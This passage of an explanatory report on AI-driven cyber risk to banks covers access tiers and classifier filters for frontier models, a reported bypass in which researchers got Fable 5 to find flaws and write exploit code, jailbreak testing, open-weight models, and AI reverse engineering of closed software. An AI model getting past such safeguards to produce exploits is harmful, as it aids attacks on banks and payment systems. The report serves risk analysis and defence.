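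The absence of such attacks has several possible explanations, with different implications for the future. Banks may have patched in time, or their other defences may have held. The strongest models may not have reached the people who would misuse them. Criminals may avoid disabling payment systems because they prefer victims who can pay, but that would not restrain a hostile government that wanted to cause damage.

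## Whether restricted access and closed financial software still protect

The IMF said in May that two things limited the danger for now. The strongest models were not widely available, and the closed software written for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source software. It expected both protections to erode quickly as developers trained more models, AI capabilities spread and leaks occurred.

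Access restrictions changed first. In April, most people could not buy a model of Mythos Preview's class. On 9 June, a month after the IMF's post, Anthropic began selling one to the public with its hacking skills blocked. Filters and identity checks now keep most people from using those skills.

### Who may use which model

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who may use it | Cyber restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
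| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, and about 200 from June | Few built-in limits, but partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| By May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Refuses far fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.5 |
| June | Fable 5 | General public | Passes cyber security requests to a weaker model |
| June | Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards lifted |
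| September | GPT-6 Astra | General public | Full cyber abilities only for a limited group of testers |
| November | Fable 5.2 | General public | Blocks exploit writing and penetration testing |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants | Vary by access tier |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Fable's filters as classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from answering, so that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive skills, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters. A week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

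The first release lasted three days. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company then tested weaker models on the same flaws. Several could find them all, and every model tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. A retrained classifier now blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June.

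A universal jailbreak would be much worse because it would unlock a wide range of harmful requests at once. Outside researchers found none in more than 1,000 hours of trying before the launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 60% fewer cyber security requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The 60% drop doesn't show whether they are. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them from attackers, and the new one blocks 400. If those 400 include all 50 of the attackers' requests, the change only spares honest users. If they include only 20, then 30 of the attackers' requests now get through, even though the total number of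 blocks fell by the same 60%.

OpenAI also sells a filtered model to the public and gives vetted users more access. In an example from its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, someone asks the ordinary GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a published flaw, and the model declines or the system flags the chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reported that the version restricted to vetted users scored about the same as Mythos on attack benchmarks.

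The same split applied to GPT-6 Astra (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The stakes were higher by then. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's core and built working exploits for them in expert-led tests. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Some safeguards still apply to approved users of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and the company does not guarantee them access to every specialised model.

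By December, using Mythos 5.2 no longer required an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is open to individuals as well as organisations. It covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. An independent researcher needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
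- **Red Team Access** allows exploit development and authorised break-ins. Only organisations can apply, with evidence of their security work, and at most 75 people in each may use it.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems, including the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Access is far looser than in April, though users still need the second tier to get the exploit-writing capabilities that worried the IMF. Someone with a stolen account would bypass the identity check, which is presumably why members must use a second login check and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

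### Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months

On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as strong as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. Anthropic repeated the forecast more specifically on 2 June, saying it expected many other AI companies to have such models by then. It warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

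The forecast came true in 18 days, with Fable 5, if "available" means only that anyone can buy the model. But Cheng and colleagues were writing about exploit development, which Fable blocks, so in their sense the forecast was still open in early December, about two weeks into its period. OpenAI had caught up by September, but one rival isn't "many", and neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6 Astra gives the general public its full cyber abilities.

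Prices have fallen faster than access restrictions have loosened. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further cut of 20%. An approved user therefore pays less than 40% of Mythos Preview's April price per token for a stronger model.

### Open-weight models and leaks

Filters and identity checks work only while the developer controls how people reach the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without the filters. They can also retrain it to refuse less, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

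When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, and other models found the same flaws as Fable 5. This is good evidence that open-weight models can do routine flaw-finding, but not that they can build difficult exploits. GPT-5.5 also found the same flaws, but on ExploitBench's standard scaffold it fully exploited none of the 41 browser flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 21.

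Anthropic's comparison has no ExploitBench or ExploitGym scores for Kimi, so it doesn't show how many months behind open-weight models are at building exploits. An open-weight model that fully exploited about 21 of the 41 flaws would match Mythos Preview's score, but a fair test would now need newer flaws, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

About 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse the suspension of Fable 5, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Attackers also don't need the best model for every job. The PaperCut attacker, for example, used a DeepSeek model.

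The evidence of leaks is thin. According to an unconfirmed headline on the website VKTR, an unauthorised group "reportedly" accessed Anthropic's most dangerous AI, presumably Mythos Preview, days after its launch. Access to a running model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can revoke access. In the autumn, Anthropic confirmed an intrusion into its business systems, but the intrusion did not expose any weights.

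### Attacking a program without its source code

Programmers write source code in a form that people can read. In the earlier invoice program, the faulty line would amount to "copy the customer name into this 64-character space", and a careful reader might notice that nothing checks the name's length.

A supplier of closed software usually ships only the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions. Most of the names and comments are gone, and the faulty line has become a few instructions that copy bytes from one numbered location to another. To understand the mistake, an attacker has to work out that those bytes are a customer's name. This work, called reverse engineering, can take a skilled person weeks on a large program.

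Missing source code therefore slows attackers but doesn't stop them. Carlini and colleagues warned in April that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker, because models get through tedious steps quickly. They were writing about protections built into software, but the warning applies equally to missing source code.

The researchers' own tests support this. Mythos Preview took compiled programs with the names removed and wrote plausible source code for them. The researchers then asked it to look for flaws in the reconstructed code and check them against the original program, which matters because plausible code can be wrong. The model found flaws and built exploits in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including remote attacks that could knock servers offline and chains of flaws that gave an ordinary user full control of a desktop computer.

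Carlini and colleagues gave no success rate or cost for this work, and did not compare it with the same search on open code. Closed software can clearly be attacked this way, but we don't know how much harder it still is to attack than open software. None of their examples was banking software, and Schneier's point that models are probably weakest on unfamiliar programs applies here too.

In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues list AI's "more limited effectiveness" against bespoke systems as a mitigating factor. Elsewhere they warn that advanced models can exploit old or specialised code in programming languages that few human attackers know. Both claims can be true, because a model may be able to analyse an old language well but lack information about what a particular bank's program is supposed to do. It needs that information to spot a logic flaw, such as a payment that skips an approval.

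Reverse engineering also requires a copy of the program. Attackers can often get one if the supplier sells the program to hundreds of banks or offers it as a phone app. If a program runs only on one bank's own servers, an outsider can send it requests and study the replies, but can't reverse engineer the code without breaking in first. Secrecy protects these programs better, and better reverse engineering does little to weaken that protection.

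Defenders could use the same technique on programs they have bought, if their contracts allow it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service for code that customers own. A bank can use it on its own programs but would still depend on its suppliers for the rest.

### What closed banking software leaves exposed

Even a perfectly secure banking program protects only part of a bank. The program runs on an ordinary operating system, often on a cloud provider's servers, and staff may use it through an ordinary browser. An attacker who controls the operating system can shut down the program or read its files without finding a flaw in it.

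If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a bank through common software and, independently, a 5% chance of getting in through its closed banking program, the chance that at least one route works is 24%. Removing every flaw from the banking program would lower that only to 20%.

Closed software protects better against theft than against the IMF's worst case, in which payments stop altogether. A thief has to understand the software well enough to create a payment that looks genuine, while an attacker who wants to stop payments only needs to disable the machines it runs on.

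### Banks in poorer countries

Adrian and colleagues argue that AI could widen a "global security divide". Banks in emerging and developing economies run much the same operating systems and cloud services as banks elsewhere, but often have less money for defence, weaker supervision and less access to the best defensive tools. They also rely more on small suppliers for specialised financial programs. These programs are less exposed to AI, but the suppliers can be slower to patch them.

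The exposure formula D − E shows how the slow patching can outweigh the protection. The slow bank in the earlier example was exposed for 29.5 days when an exploit took half a day to build. An attacker might need 20 days to build one for a small supplier's program, but if the bank needs 90 days to get the patch working, it is exposed for 70 days. If AI later cuts the attacker's time to two days, the exposure rises to 88 days. These numbers are invented, and the June Note's passage on the divide gives no patching times for any country.

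Cheaper exploits increase the danger most for programs that few banks use. A break-in at one bank is also more likely to cause problems beyond that bank if it handles most payments in a small country.

Some defenders outside the United States have gained access to the strongest models since April. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, also got access. Anthropic said it intended to reach many more countries. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 partners at the time.

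Many of the new partners maintain software that organisations around the world use, so their fixes can help a bank that has no access. But the bank has to install the fixes first, and they don't cover software that isn't widely shared, such as a program that a small local supplier wrote for three banks.

The export controls also showed how quickly foreign defenders can lose access. When the US government began to relax them on 26 June, a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international partners.

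Since then, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has opened a more direct route. A small bank could provide nearly everything required for the lowest tier. The second tier is harder to qualify for, because an in-house team has to show evidence such as a recognised security certificate or a reward programme for reported flaws that has run for at least a year, and many small banks have neither.

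None of these measures is specifically for poorer countries. Anthropic's largest new source of help, a $35 million fund of credits announced in August, is for securing open-source software, so small suppliers of closed-source banking software would not qualify.
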